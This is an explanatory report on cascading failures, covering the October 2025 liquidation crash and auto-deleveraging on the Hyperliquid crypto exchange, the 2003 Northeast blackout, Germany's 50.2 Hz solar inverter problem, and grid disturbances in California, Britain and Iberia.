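Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, found that the number of active liquidators on Ethereum grew by a third between late 2024 and late 2026. Wu also found that when AI coding services failed, developers released fewer new trading programs, but arbitrage bots already running carried on as usual. Developers thus seem to use AI to build such bots, but not to make the bots' second-to-second decisions.

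### How a futures exchange closes a position

Most of the money in the October crash was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Some exchanges let traders hold positions worth up to 125 times their collateral.

Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of bitcoin futures. A 10 per cent fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange liquidates the position after a fall of 9 per cent, when $100 is left. If it can sell at that price or slightly below, the trader's deposit covers the loss. But in a crash the next buyer may offer 12 per cent less than the trader paid. The loss is then $1,200, and the exchange is $200 short.

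Exchanges keep an insurance fund for losses from liquidations. Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its trades and liquidations, also has a backstop pool, funded by other users, that takes over failing positions without selling them on the open market.

If these reserves are not enough, the exchange's last resort is *auto-deleveraging*, which closes profitable positions to cover losses that liquidation left unpaid. Suppose another trader had bet $10,000 on a fall from the same starting price and is now $1,200 ahead. The exchange closes the two positions against each other at the price where the loser's deposit runs out, 10 per cent below the start, so the winner receives $1,000 instead of $1,200. The exchange sells nothing in the open market, so this step does not push the price down, but the winner also gives up any profit from a further fall.

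### 10 October 2025

The shock was an unscheduled announcement of 100 per cent tariffs on Chinese imports. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) cites an industry estimate that exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours.

The most detailed record comes from Hyperliquid. In his preprint on the branching ratio, Garcia Seuma dates the start of the crash there to 20:50 UTC. Over the next half hour, forced sales worth $644 million reached the order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell. In the worst minute, 21:19, Hyperliquid closed another set of positions through $641 million in forced sales. The order book took only a tenth of these, and the backstop absorbed the other $576 million. Auto-deleveraging ran from 21:16 to 21:27 in 16 waves. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2026) counts 34,983 separate closures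 in 19,337 accounts.

By 21:50 the forced selling was nearly over. The total size of open positions on Hyperliquid had dropped by 45 to 70 per cent, depending on the cryptocurrency, compared with about 25 per cent for bitcoin futures on Binance, a much larger exchange.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the crash range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $19 billion because they count different things.

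| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $19 billion | Positions closed by force on all exchanges, over several hours |
| $2.1 billion | Positions closed on Hyperliquid in 12 minutes, in about 160 cryptocurrencies |
| About $1.96 billion | Forced sales on Hyperliquid after 20:50, including those the backstop absorbed |
| $733 million | Forced sales after 20:50 that reached Hyperliquid's order book |
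| $100 million | Losses on Hyperliquid beyond the losing accounts' collateral |

All of these figures except the last measure the size of positions rather than the money people lost. The trader in the example lost $1,000, but the liquidation adds $10,000 to the total. If every position had been ten times its collateral, $19 billion of liquidations would have wiped out $1.9 billion of deposits.

The $1.96 billion total is calculated from Garcia Seuma's finding that the backstop absorbed 63 per cent of forced sales, with the $733 million as the remaining 37 per cent. The total is close to Chitra's $2.1 billion, but this may be a coincidence. Garcia Seuma's figure covers almost 16 hours. It may also leave out other cryptocurrencies, because he maps the sales onto bitcoin prices. Chitra describes the $2.1 billion in one place as liquidations and in another as positions closed by auto-deleveraging.

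The $19 billion figure is the hardest to check because Binance no longer publishes its files of individual liquidations for any date. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate Binance's share by adding up individual sales, as they can for Hyperliquid.

### The branching ratio on one exchange

Hyperliquid's records allowed Garcia Seuma to estimate both factors of the branching ratio λ during the crash itself.

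| Period (UTC) | Price effect of a $10 million forced sale | Forced selling per 1 per cent fall | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 0.10% | $3.1 million | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | 0.10% | $9.8 million | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | 0.03% | $59 million | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | 0.21% | $6.8 million | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | 2.4% | $0.1 million | 0.03 |

At λ = 0.2, each $100 million of initial selling grows to $125 million, which is far from a runaway chain. On these figures, the crash was so violent mainly because the first fall in price crossed many liquidation thresholds.

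He supports the estimate with a simpler calculation. Of the $733 million that reached the order book, 88 per cent arrived in the first thirty minutes. If those sales were the initial shock and the rest were its consequences, λ is 0.12. But a liquidation engine can act within seconds, so a chain reaction could run through many rounds in half an hour, and this method would count all of them as part of the shock and detect only slower feedback.

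The figures in the table do not have this problem, but they depend on the surprising result that each dollar of forced sales seems to have moved the price only a third as much in the worst half hour as on the previous day. If it had moved the price as much as before, λ would have been about 0.6. By another of his measures, the trading costs implied by Hyperliquid's order book were on average three to nine times higher in the crash. The order book measure describes the prices on offer rather than the average effect of actual sales, so the two are not interchangeable. Still, a λ of 0.2 is less certain than the closeness of his two estimates suggests. A third estimate, based on how forced sales cluster in time, fell during the crash, but he trusts only the direction of that change.

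On balance, the evidence counts against a runaway chain of liquidations inside Hyperliquid, but it does not measure feedback between exchanges. Arbitrageurs trade on both Hyperliquid and Binance, so a forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower the price on Binance, which may then liquidate its own customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten equal exchanges share the same price and that each dollar of forced selling on one exchange triggers another $0.15 there, so λ is 0.15. If a sale on one exchange lowers the price on all ten by the full amount, it triggers ten times as much forced selling, and λ for the whole market is 1.5. If arbitrageurs instead spread the sale evenly over the ten order books, the price on each falls a tenth as far, and λ for the whole market stays at 0.15. Hyperliquid's records cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

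The backstop probably lowered λ as well, because without it the order book would have had to absorb about 2.7 times as much forced selling. Garcia Seuma therefore predicts a higher λ on exchanges without such a pool. He contrasts this with Binance, which later reimbursed customers $283 million, but he also notes a problem with how Binance priced collateral. Because that is a separate problem, the payment is weak evidence about the effect of backstops.

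### Looking for a warning

If the crash was mostly a large shock meeting many thresholds, measurements taken beforehand might have shown how bad it would be. Garcia Seuma had already found λ to be a poor warning, and neither the amount of borrowing in the market nor the price effect of trades, tested separately, predicted the severity of crashes. He could not test the measurement the theory suggests, a detailed map of the thresholds near the current price, because Hyperliquid's record of individual liquidations begins in May 2025 and covers only one of his seven crashes. Such a map may still prove useful.

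In his other preprint, he looked for signs that markets recover more slowly from small disturbances before a crash, as some physical systems do before a sudden change. Bitcoin's price showed this slowing before five of the seven crashes, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news, including the one in October 2025. The balance between eager buyers and eager sellers varied less before all six crashes with suitable data, but in two of the six the change was within the range of ordinary days. He is the sole author of both preprints, and they cover the same seven crashes, so neither is an independent check on the other.

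### How much auto-deleveraging took

Traders whose winning positions were closed complained that Hyperliquid had taken more than it needed. Chitra, who works at the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, replayed the twelve minutes with and without auto-deleveraging. He estimated that the losing accounts owed $100.1 million more than their collateral and that the winners gave up $60.1 million. By his measure, only $15.1 million was necessary, so Hyperliquid took $45 million too much, or up to $51.7 million if the closed positions are valued a few seconds later.

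The $60.1 million is four times the amount Chitra considers necessary but only 60 per cent of the losers' total debt, so whether it is excessive depends on the benchmark. Chitra's estimate counts only the positions that auto-deleveraging closed, multiplying the size of each by the gap between the market price and the price at which it closed. The total debt also includes liquidated accounts whose losses fell elsewhere.

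An earlier version of Chitra's analysis gave much larger figures. Sepper (2026), in *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)*, still repeats the earlier estimates of a $304.5 million deficit, $704.6 million taken from winners, and an overuse of eight times, although $704.6 million is only 2.3 times $304.5 million. Chitra revised his method after critics pointed out that exchanges take winners' profits but not their collateral. The different definition cut the estimated deficit by two thirds using the same public data. Even Hyperliquid's data leave out some internal accounting, so he calls his result a reconstruction.

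Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, question whether auto-deleveraging must take anything from winners. If the exchange closes a position at a fair market price, the trader has as much money afterwards as before. They also cite a study of the Hyperliquid records that found many winners came out ahead, because the exchange closed their bets on falling prices when prices were near their lowest. The winner in the earlier example, who received $1,000 when the price was 10 per cent below its starting level, would have had only $500 if the position had stayed open until the price recovered to 5 per cent below that level.

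The two findings are compatible, since Chitra values positions within five seconds of closing and the other study covers what happened later. But the rebound is a poor defence of the rule, because nobody could count on it. Results also varied with the wave in which a trader's position closed. For instance, a trader who had bet against bitcoin to offset a holding of ether could lose that protection while ether was still falling, and might then have to sell the ether too.

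### Other rules for choosing accounts

Over 95 per cent of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that decide which winning positions to close first by multiplying percentage profit by leverage. The exchange closes the top-ranked position completely before moving to the next. Critics have proposed sharing the closures among winners in proportion, or starting with the most leveraged positions.

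| Account | Position | Leverage | Profit | Closed by the queue | Closed in proportion to size | Closed by highest leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 10 | 5% | 0 | $3.3 million | $5 million |
| B | $6 million | 6 | 10% | $6 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| C | $2 million | 2 | 15% | 0 | $0.7 million | 0 |

The queue closes B's entire position and leaves A's unchanged, even though A is the account most likely to fail if prices reverse. The leverage rule reduces A's position until its leverage matches B's, then reduces both positions until each account has a leverage of 5.

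Campbell and colleagues prove that, for a single asset, the leverage rule minimises the exchange's risk of further losses. For accounts that hold several assets, they adjust the rule to spare those with offsetting positions. Applied to the October data, their rules gave a lower expected loss than Hyperliquid's choices. But the rules are designed to protect the exchange, and a trader might reasonably care more about equal treatment.

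Chitra favours proportional sharing as the fairest rule, although he warns that cautious traders would pay for reckless traders' risks and might leave. In *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) replayed the 16 waves under several rules. The total gap across the waves between what the exchange took and what it needed was $53.8 million under the queue and $3 million under a proportional rule that used only information available at the time. Much of that improvement comes from taking a smaller total, which an exchange could also do with a queue. The replay keeps prices and traders' behaviour fixed, so it cannot show whether another rule would have calmed the market or kept more people trading.

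At the end of November 2025, the total size of open positions on Hyperliquid was still almost 50% below its pre-crash level, while Binance's total had recovered. Some traders blamed auto-deleveraging, but Binance ranks accounts for it by the same formula, so the ranking rule alone cannot explain the difference.

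## Relay and control-room logs of the 2003 Northeast blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Engineers later calculated how the loss of one line affected the rest of the grid. They could do this because the laws of physics determine those effects. By contrast, Hyperliquid's records cannot show how a forced sale there affected other exchanges.

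The U.S. and Canadian governments set up an inquiry the next day. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost demand at 61,800 MW and the longest wait for power in the United States at four days. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) gives more than 70,000 MW and two days. The reports differ on both figures even though they are not independent, since NERC's engineers did much of the analysis for both. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

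### Heavy load that looks like a short circuit

Grid operators can rarely steer electricity along a chosen line. It divides among all the available paths, and more of it flows through those with lower impedance, or opposition to alternating current. Suppose four equal lines carry 1,200 MW into a city, 300 MW each. If one disconnects, the city still draws 1,200 MW, so the other three almost immediately carry 400 MW each. The extra current heats the lines, which expand and sag closer to the ground.

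A protective relay is a device that disconnects a power line or machine when its measurements cross a threshold. The most common kind on long-distance lines, the distance relay, divides voltage by current:

*Z* = *V*/*I*.

In a short circuit the voltage drops and the current jumps, so *Z* becomes small. Each kilometre of wire between the relay and the fault adds impedance, so *Z* also indicates how far away the fault is. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line, and the relay trips (disconnects the line) immediately if the fault is there. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the end of the line and has a short delay. Zone 3 reaches much further and usually has a delay of one or two seconds, because it is a backup in case equipment closer to a distant fault fails.

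Suppose a line has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre, and its zone 3 covers everything below 80 ohms, or 200 kilometres.

| Condition | Voltage | Current | *Z* | Relay's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 200,000 V | 1,000 A | 200 ohms | No fault within reach |
| Heavy load, normal voltage | 200,000 V | 2,160 A | 93 ohms | No fault within reach |
| Same heavy load, low voltage | 180,000 V | 2,400 A | 75 ohms | Fault about 190 km away |

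The power delivered is the same in the last two rows. Delivering it at a lower voltage takes more current, so a 10 per cent drop in voltage lowers *Z* by 19 per cent. Real relays also compare the timing of voltage and current, which the example leaves out, but they can make the same mistake.

### The slow hours

FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron, ran its grid supervised by a regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). MISO had a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to estimate the power flow on every line. A second program uses those estimates to test what would happen if any one line or power station failed.

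From 12:15 the estimator could not produce a usable result because its model had the wrong status for one line. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix the problem, then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. By the time staff noticed, at about 14:40, a tree had put another line out of service in southern Ohio, and the model still showed that line as working. Losing the line barely changed the flow of power around Cleveland, but the mismatch kept the estimator from solving until 15:41.

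FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled at 14:14 while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators stopped receiving alarms, as they would if the grid were running normally, and the system had no way to alert them that the alarm program had failed.

GE, which supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program act at almost the same moment. Two processes in the alarm software could write to the same data at once. When they did, they corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. FirstEnergy had used the system since 1995, and its staff said they had never seen this kind of failure.

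At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. A backup server took over automatically, but it received the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, and its start-up checks showed every program running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The technicians did not ask the control room whether alarms had returned and first heard of the alarm problem at 15:42.

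An identical backup works well against faults that affect one machine, such as a broken disk. If each of two servers is down 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down only 0.01 per cent of the time. If the fault is in software or data that they share, the second fails whenever the first does, so both are down 1 per cent of the time. On the afternoon of the blackout, the operators decided against a complete restart because it would have left them with even fewer tools while it ran. A complete restart early the next morning cleared the fault.

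Meanwhile FirstEnergy was losing its main lines into Cleveland and Akron.

| Time | 345-kilovolt line | Load, as a share of FirstEnergy's emergency rating | Reason for disconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | About 120% | Relay treated load as a fault |

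Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. From 15:39, the smaller 138-kilovolt lines also began to overload and sag into objects below them. Sixteen eventually failed, and customers around Akron using about 600 MW lost power.

The operators had other sources of information. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had seen nothing. A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna–Juniper line touch a tree, but the report the control room received named a different line. At about 15:35 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant described swings on his meters and said, "I know something ain't right." The people in the control room trusted their own screens and thought the trouble was on someone else's system. The shift supervisor did not tell his manager that they seemed to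 be losing the system until about 15:45.

### The fast minutes

The relay on the Sammis–Star line tripped as designed, although there was no short circuit. The line's current was about 20 per cent above FirstEnergy's limit and the voltage at one end had dropped to about 91 per cent of normal, which put *Z* in zone 3. For the next three minutes the grid settled after each loss. Then two more lines tripped in Ohio, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, and the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW.

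Five lines in Michigan disconnected within about two seconds, starting at 16:10:36, and the last large line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania followed. Outside power could then reach Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit only by going around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. A surge of 3,700 MW crossed from Ontario into Michigan. Relays between Pennsylvania and New York treated the surge as a fault and tripped, and by 16:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

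The Northeast had been importing power, so it now had more demand than generation, and its voltage and frequency became unstable. Generators have relays that disconnect them under such conditions to prevent damage. Each generator that disconnected worsened the shortage. The region broke into smaller islands, some of which lost power. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

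### Where the cascade stopped

The Task Force gives several reasons why the blackout ended where it did. Swings in voltage and current weaken with distance, so relays further away measured smaller disturbances. The dense high-voltage networks of PJM and AEP could absorb more of the surge than the parts of Ohio and Michigan where the cascade spread, which had fewer lines to share the load. Québec was connected to its neighbours mainly by direct-current links, which do not easily transmit such swings.

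Some islands also had enough, or nearly enough, generation to meet their demand. Most of New England stayed energised together with Canada's Maritime Provinces, and so did about half of western New York. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest, helped stabilise these areas.

The disconnections that spread the blackout also limited its extent. When the lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped, the Northeast lost power it badly needed, but the disturbance could no longer spread south. About nine tenths of the demand on the eastern grid was outside the affected region.

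### Relays, trees and people

After the Sammis–Star line tripped, zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach as far, tripped thirteen other important lines in Ohio and Michigan in under five minutes. The Task Force called these relays the "common mode of failure" that accelerated the cascade's geographic spread. Their settings differed because a relay's reach depends on its line. Some zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than twice the length of their lines, with no added delay. But all the relays used the ratio of voltage to current to detect faults, and heavy load with low voltage lowered that ratio everywhere.

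The Task Force estimated that, without these trips, each overloaded line might have lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something. It based this partly on one 138-kilovolt line that had carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes. One line is weak evidence, since wind and ground clearance vary. But even a short delay might have given operators time to act, though it is unclear whether they would have. MISO's analysis tools had returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the Sammis–Star trip, and FirstEnergy had begun to understand its position.

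The case that trees started the blackout is stronger. All three lines that trees put out of service were loaded below their emergency ratings, and the Task Force's model shows that the grid was within its limits until the first of them failed. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry. Neglected trees were partly a common trigger, because they had grown too tall under several lines. Feedback added to the danger, because each lost line made the others heat up and sag.

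FirstEnergy had an hour to respond between the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line and the Sammis–Star trip, but poor awareness turned a local problem into a regional one. Better awareness alone might not have been enough, because the company had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell, it could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies.

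Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work, but a grid needs it to maintain voltage. Cleveland and Akron had little to spare, and the shortage helped the cascade spread because low voltage makes heavy load look more like a fault to relays. According to the Task Force, however, there was just enough reactive power to keep voltage stable, though low, after each line loss, and the blackout was not a voltage collapse, in which falling voltage and a lack of reactive power make each other worse.

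We cannot assign each factor a percentage share of the blackout, because it probably took several of them together to cause it. On this evidence, trees and poor awareness explain why northern Ohio was in danger, and the relays help to explain why the trouble spread so far and so fast. The Task Force's list of causes for the Ohio phase gives a somewhat different impression because it deliberately ties each cause to an organisation that failed in a duty, which leaves no obvious place for a relay that worked as designed.

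Similar human failures occurred before 2003. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the closing chapter of its technical report, lists tree contacts, operators' poor visibility of the system, inadequate training and a lack of reactive power in earlier large blackouts, including those of 1965 and 1996. Like most evidence on such episodes, the comparison includes only cases in which the system failed.

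### Logs and simulations

Recorders on lines and at power stations provide the best evidence for the order of events. They show that the Sammis–Star line tripped before the lines in Michigan, and without a short circuit. But NERC's investigators had to reconcile conflicting times for thousands of events. The times on MISO's telephone recordings, for instance, were 53 minutes behind Ohio time. An entry in a handwritten log at FirstEnergy records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the operator may have added it later, so it is poor evidence that anyone knew at the time. The Task Force recommended that grid companies use recorders with synchronised clocks.

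The investigators used a computer model of the grid to estimate what would have happened if FirstEnergy had cut off some customers early, which the logs could not show. In the model, shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 brought the Sammis–Star line back to roughly its rated load, and the Task Force concluded that this could have averted the blackout. Shedding 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would also have prevented the Sammis–Star trip, although it might not have kept the Star–South Canton line from touching the tree beneath it.

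The 1,500 MW was about 2 per cent of the demand that the blackout cut off, but about an eighth of FirstEnergy's own load. An operator would have had to cut power to that share of the load to prevent a disaster that nobody in the control room could yet see. The model shows that this would probably have worked, but it does not show that anyone was likely to do it. The model is also more reliable for the hours when events moved slowly than for the final minutes. The simulation had reached only 16:10:40 when the Task Force published its report, and the investigators warned that they might never be able to prove their account of the fastest events completely.

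### New rules for relays

In March 2010, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a NERC rule on how much load a relay must tolerate (*Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*, 2010). NERC explained that relays should not limit the power a line can carry or interfere with operators protecting the grid, but must still detect every fault. In general, a relay must not trip at or below 150 per cent of a line's highest seasonal rating, calculated at 85 per cent of normal voltage. Some other lines have their own criteria. For lines with series capacitors, which let a line carry more power, NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-023-3* sets the minimum at 115 per cent of the capacitor's highest emergency rating or of the most power the line can transfer, whichever is greater.

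A relay that met the general criterion would probably have kept the Sammis–Star line connected when it was loaded to 120 per cent of its rating at 91 per cent voltage. Such a relay might not have prevented the line trip at 16:09:06, when voltage was down to 80 per cent. The rule also deals with steady overload better than with the power swings of the last minutes. According to Balch's *FERC Issues Order No. 733 Approving and Directing Certain Modifications to PRC-023-1* (2010), a law firm's note, the commission gave NERC 120 days to report on relays that trip during swings from which the grid would have recovered.

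It is hard to say how many cascades the rule has prevented. Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout* lists mandatory reliability standards, in force since June 2007, among the recommendations that the industry has carried out, but their adoption is not evidence of their effect. Blackouts on this scale are so rare that years without one prove little, and better tree clearance and operator training would also reduce the risk. A more direct test would be to count the times a line stayed connected under the new relay settings while carrying a load that would have tripped it under the old ones.

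## Forecasts and field records of identical protection settings on power grids

North American regulators changed their relay rules after a blackout exposed the danger. In Germany, engineers found a dangerous setting on hundreds of thousands of solar installations before it cut off anyone's power. They could do so because the setting came from a published rule. Requirements from 2005 and 2006 made generators on local networks switch off immediately if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz (Hz).

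According to Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys, solar power played a negligible role in Germany at the time. By mid-2012 the country had about 31 gigawatts of it, around 70 per cent of which was on local networks.

### The 50.2 Hz problem

Europe's grid carries alternating current at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz), and all the large generators turn in step with it. If they produce more power than customers use, they speed up and the frequency rises, and if they produce too little, they slow down and it falls. Solar inverters convert the panels' direct current into alternating current. The frequency is almost the same across the continent, so if it rose to 50.2 Hz, inverters from Bavaria to the Baltic coast would all measure that value at practically the same moment.

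The rule made sense for a single inverter, because switching off a generator reduces a surplus. But on a sunny day, around 9 GW could switch off together, while the European grid had reserves to replace only 3 GW, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a web page of the German economics ministry (BMWi). Döring gives 14 GW as the worst case for 2012.

If a fault in Europe leaves a surplus of 2 GW and the frequency rises to 50.2 Hz, switching off 2 GW of solar power would restore the balance. Switching off 9 GW would instead turn the surplus into a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice the reserve.

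If the thresholds were spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz, each rise of 0.1 Hz would switch off a thirteenth of the 9 GW, or about 0.7 GW. At roughly 50.5 Hz, 2 GW would be off, which would eliminate the surplus and stop the frequency from rising.

| Solar power on the grid | All inverters switch off at 50.2 Hz | Thresholds spread from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 9 GW | Shortage of 7 GW | Balance at about 50.5 Hz |
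| 14 GW | Shortage of 12 GW | Balance at about 50.4 Hz |

The example leaves out the reserve and the slight effect of frequency on demand. It also assumes that inverters react instantly. If delays let the frequency climb another 0.1 Hz, the grid loses 0.7 to 1.1 GW too much, which the reserve can cover.

Simultaneous reconnection is also dangerous. If all the inverters reconnect as soon as the frequency returns to normal, they recreate the surplus and switch off again. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the testing and certification company DNV, calls this the "yo-yo effect". DNV points out that no test of a single inverter could have revealed either danger, because each inverter did what the rule required.

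Spreading the thresholds works above 50 Hz because each disconnection brings the frequency back towards normal, and the spread lets disconnections stop before they overcorrect. Below 50 Hz, power is already short, and each generator that switches off makes the shortage worse. A later study for the ministry found that plants with a total capacity of 27 GW, including wind farms, would switch off at 49.5 Hz. If disconnections at 50.2 Hz had caused a large enough shortage, the frequency could have fallen to 49.5 Hz and these plants would have switched off too.

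Nobody could test this forecast on the real grid, but it was well founded. The engineers knew the threshold from the rule, and they knew that large enough shocks occurred, because the frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European disturbance in 2006, when there was little solar power to lose. They did not know how likely such a shock was on a sunny day.

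### Changing the settings

Germany's four transmission companies, its solar industry association and a forum of the electrical engineering association VDE commissioned a study of remedies from Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart. A presentation of the results, *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), proposed changing about 315,000 units totaling about 9 gigawatts. It excluded installations of 10 kilowatts or less, such as those on family homes.

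The engineers preferred to set inverters to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose and to reconnect only after the frequency had been back at 50.05 Hz for a minute. Where that was impractical, technicians would change the switch-off frequency to a randomly assigned value that varied with the type of inverter. According to the study's forecast, about two thirds of the retrofit would use these random thresholds.

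Its cost estimate was €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €550 a unit. Technicians would have to visit most sites, since few inverters below 100 kilowatts could be changed remotely. The technicians could manage 8,500 to 11,000 units a month.

New installations had to follow revised rules from January 2012, and in July an ordinance extended the change to existing ones, with a deadline at the end of 2014. Electricity customers paid for the work through network charges and the renewable energy levy. Owners who refused to cooperate risked losing their guaranteed price for solar power. Döring, whose firm had co-written the study, gave planning figures of about 400,000 units and €175 million. At 11,000 units a month the job would have taken three years, but the ordinance allowed less than two and a half, and grid companies only began contacting owners towards the end of 2012.

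### California and Britain

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. Protection cleared them normally, but solar plants cut their output after four of them. The largest cut was 1,178 MW. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of that loss to a false frequency reading. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave, and inverters that calculated frequency almost instantly from the distorted wave got a value below 57 Hz, at which their settings required them to trip within 10 milliseconds. The grid's actual frequency, normally 60 Hz in North America, never dropped below 59.867 Hz. When manufacturers played a recording of the wave into their inverters, one model reproduced the error. Its manufacturer agreed to add a five-second delay before a low-frequency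 trip. Inverters supplying about 450 MW more stopped because the voltage had dipped below 90 per cent of normal, and they took about two minutes to return to full output.

In Britain, lightning struck a line north of London at 16:52 on 9 August 2019. About 150 MW of small generators disconnected, which National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) describes as normal after such a strike. But the Hornsea offshore wind farm also cut its output by 737 MW, and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station tripped, which removed another 244 MW. The frequency fell so fast that a further 350 MW of small generators disconnected. This brought the total loss to 1,481 MW, more than the 1,000 MW held in reserve. After a gas turbine at Little Barford also tripped, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding cut off 1.1 million customers for 15 to 45 minutes.

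Hornsea and the steam turbine together lost 981 MW, just within the 1,000 MW reserve. The small generators increased that initial loss by half. Without them, the gas turbine would still have taken the total past the reserve, but only to 1,191 MW. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* cautions that the figures for small generators are estimates, because local grid companies had little detailed monitoring of them.

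About 60 trains of one class also shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. Half of them could not restart until a technician visited, so they blocked lines around London after the grid had recovered.

Rules in both countries had helped make the settings alike. Small generators need protection that stops them from feeding a local network that has been cut off from the main grid. According to MacIver (2021), in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*, many older British units were set to treat a frequency change of 0.125 Hz a second as a sign of separation. On 9 August, a shortage on the main grid caused the frequency change. A national programme was already raising the threshold to 1 Hz a second for most units.

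American makers of large solar plants used default settings from a standard for small generators on local networks, partly because the electrical code required a certificate based on that standard. They had also misread a NERC standard, which listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz in a table. The entry meant that a plant was allowed to disconnect at that frequency, but the manufacturers thought it was required to disconnect.

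The Californian record also includes shocks that had little or no effect, which is rare in this field. Eleven of the fire's 15 faults caused no recorded loss of solar power, although measurements taken about every four seconds could have missed a short one. Three large plants were producing less after the first loss, which may have made the later ones smaller. The grid operators found seven more losses by May 2017. New settings did not end such events across the West. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, a report by WECC, which oversees reliability in the region, describes a loss of 1,046 MW of solar and wind power on 25 March 2024, again after a fault that protection had cleared normally.

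### Iberia, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first in Europe in which excessive voltage drove the cascade. Spain had too much reactive power, unlike Ohio in 2003, where it was scarce and the voltage sagged. A long high-voltage line that carries little load produces more reactive power than it uses, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb the excess, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high.

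Many Spanish solar and wind plants operated at a fixed power factor, which means they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 units after cutting production to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. A plant with voltage control would absorb more as the voltage rose, regardless of its output.

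Conventional power stations did not make up the difference. Spanish rules required them to follow a target for reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time, but did not specify how they should respond to sudden changes. There was no penalty for missing the target, and ENTSO-E's expert panel found that some stations did not meet even this requirement.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
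| 12:32:57 | 355 MW trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The figure for the first reduction comes from pv magazine's account of the final report. The first trip occurred at a transformer that served generators near Granada. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, protection on its 220-kilovolt side responded to high voltage. The generators behind it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further. Each later trip had the same effect and also reduced the load on the lines that had carried the lost power, so those lines produced more reactive power. The second trip came nineteen seconds after the first, but the third came only about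 one second after the second.

The listed losses add up to about 2.5 GW, less than the 3 GW the European grid can replace. Missing power alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse, because plants also kept disconnecting in response to the voltage.

Small rooftop units probably contributed. When one switches off, the house below it draws its power from the grid instead. The panel found that more power was flowing from the main grid into local networks, which reduced the load on some high-voltage lines and raised the voltage. One inverter company reported that its small units had tripped. But Modern Power Systems describes a change of about 317 MW that could have come from rooftop units, a real increase in demand, or both. Local grid companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW.

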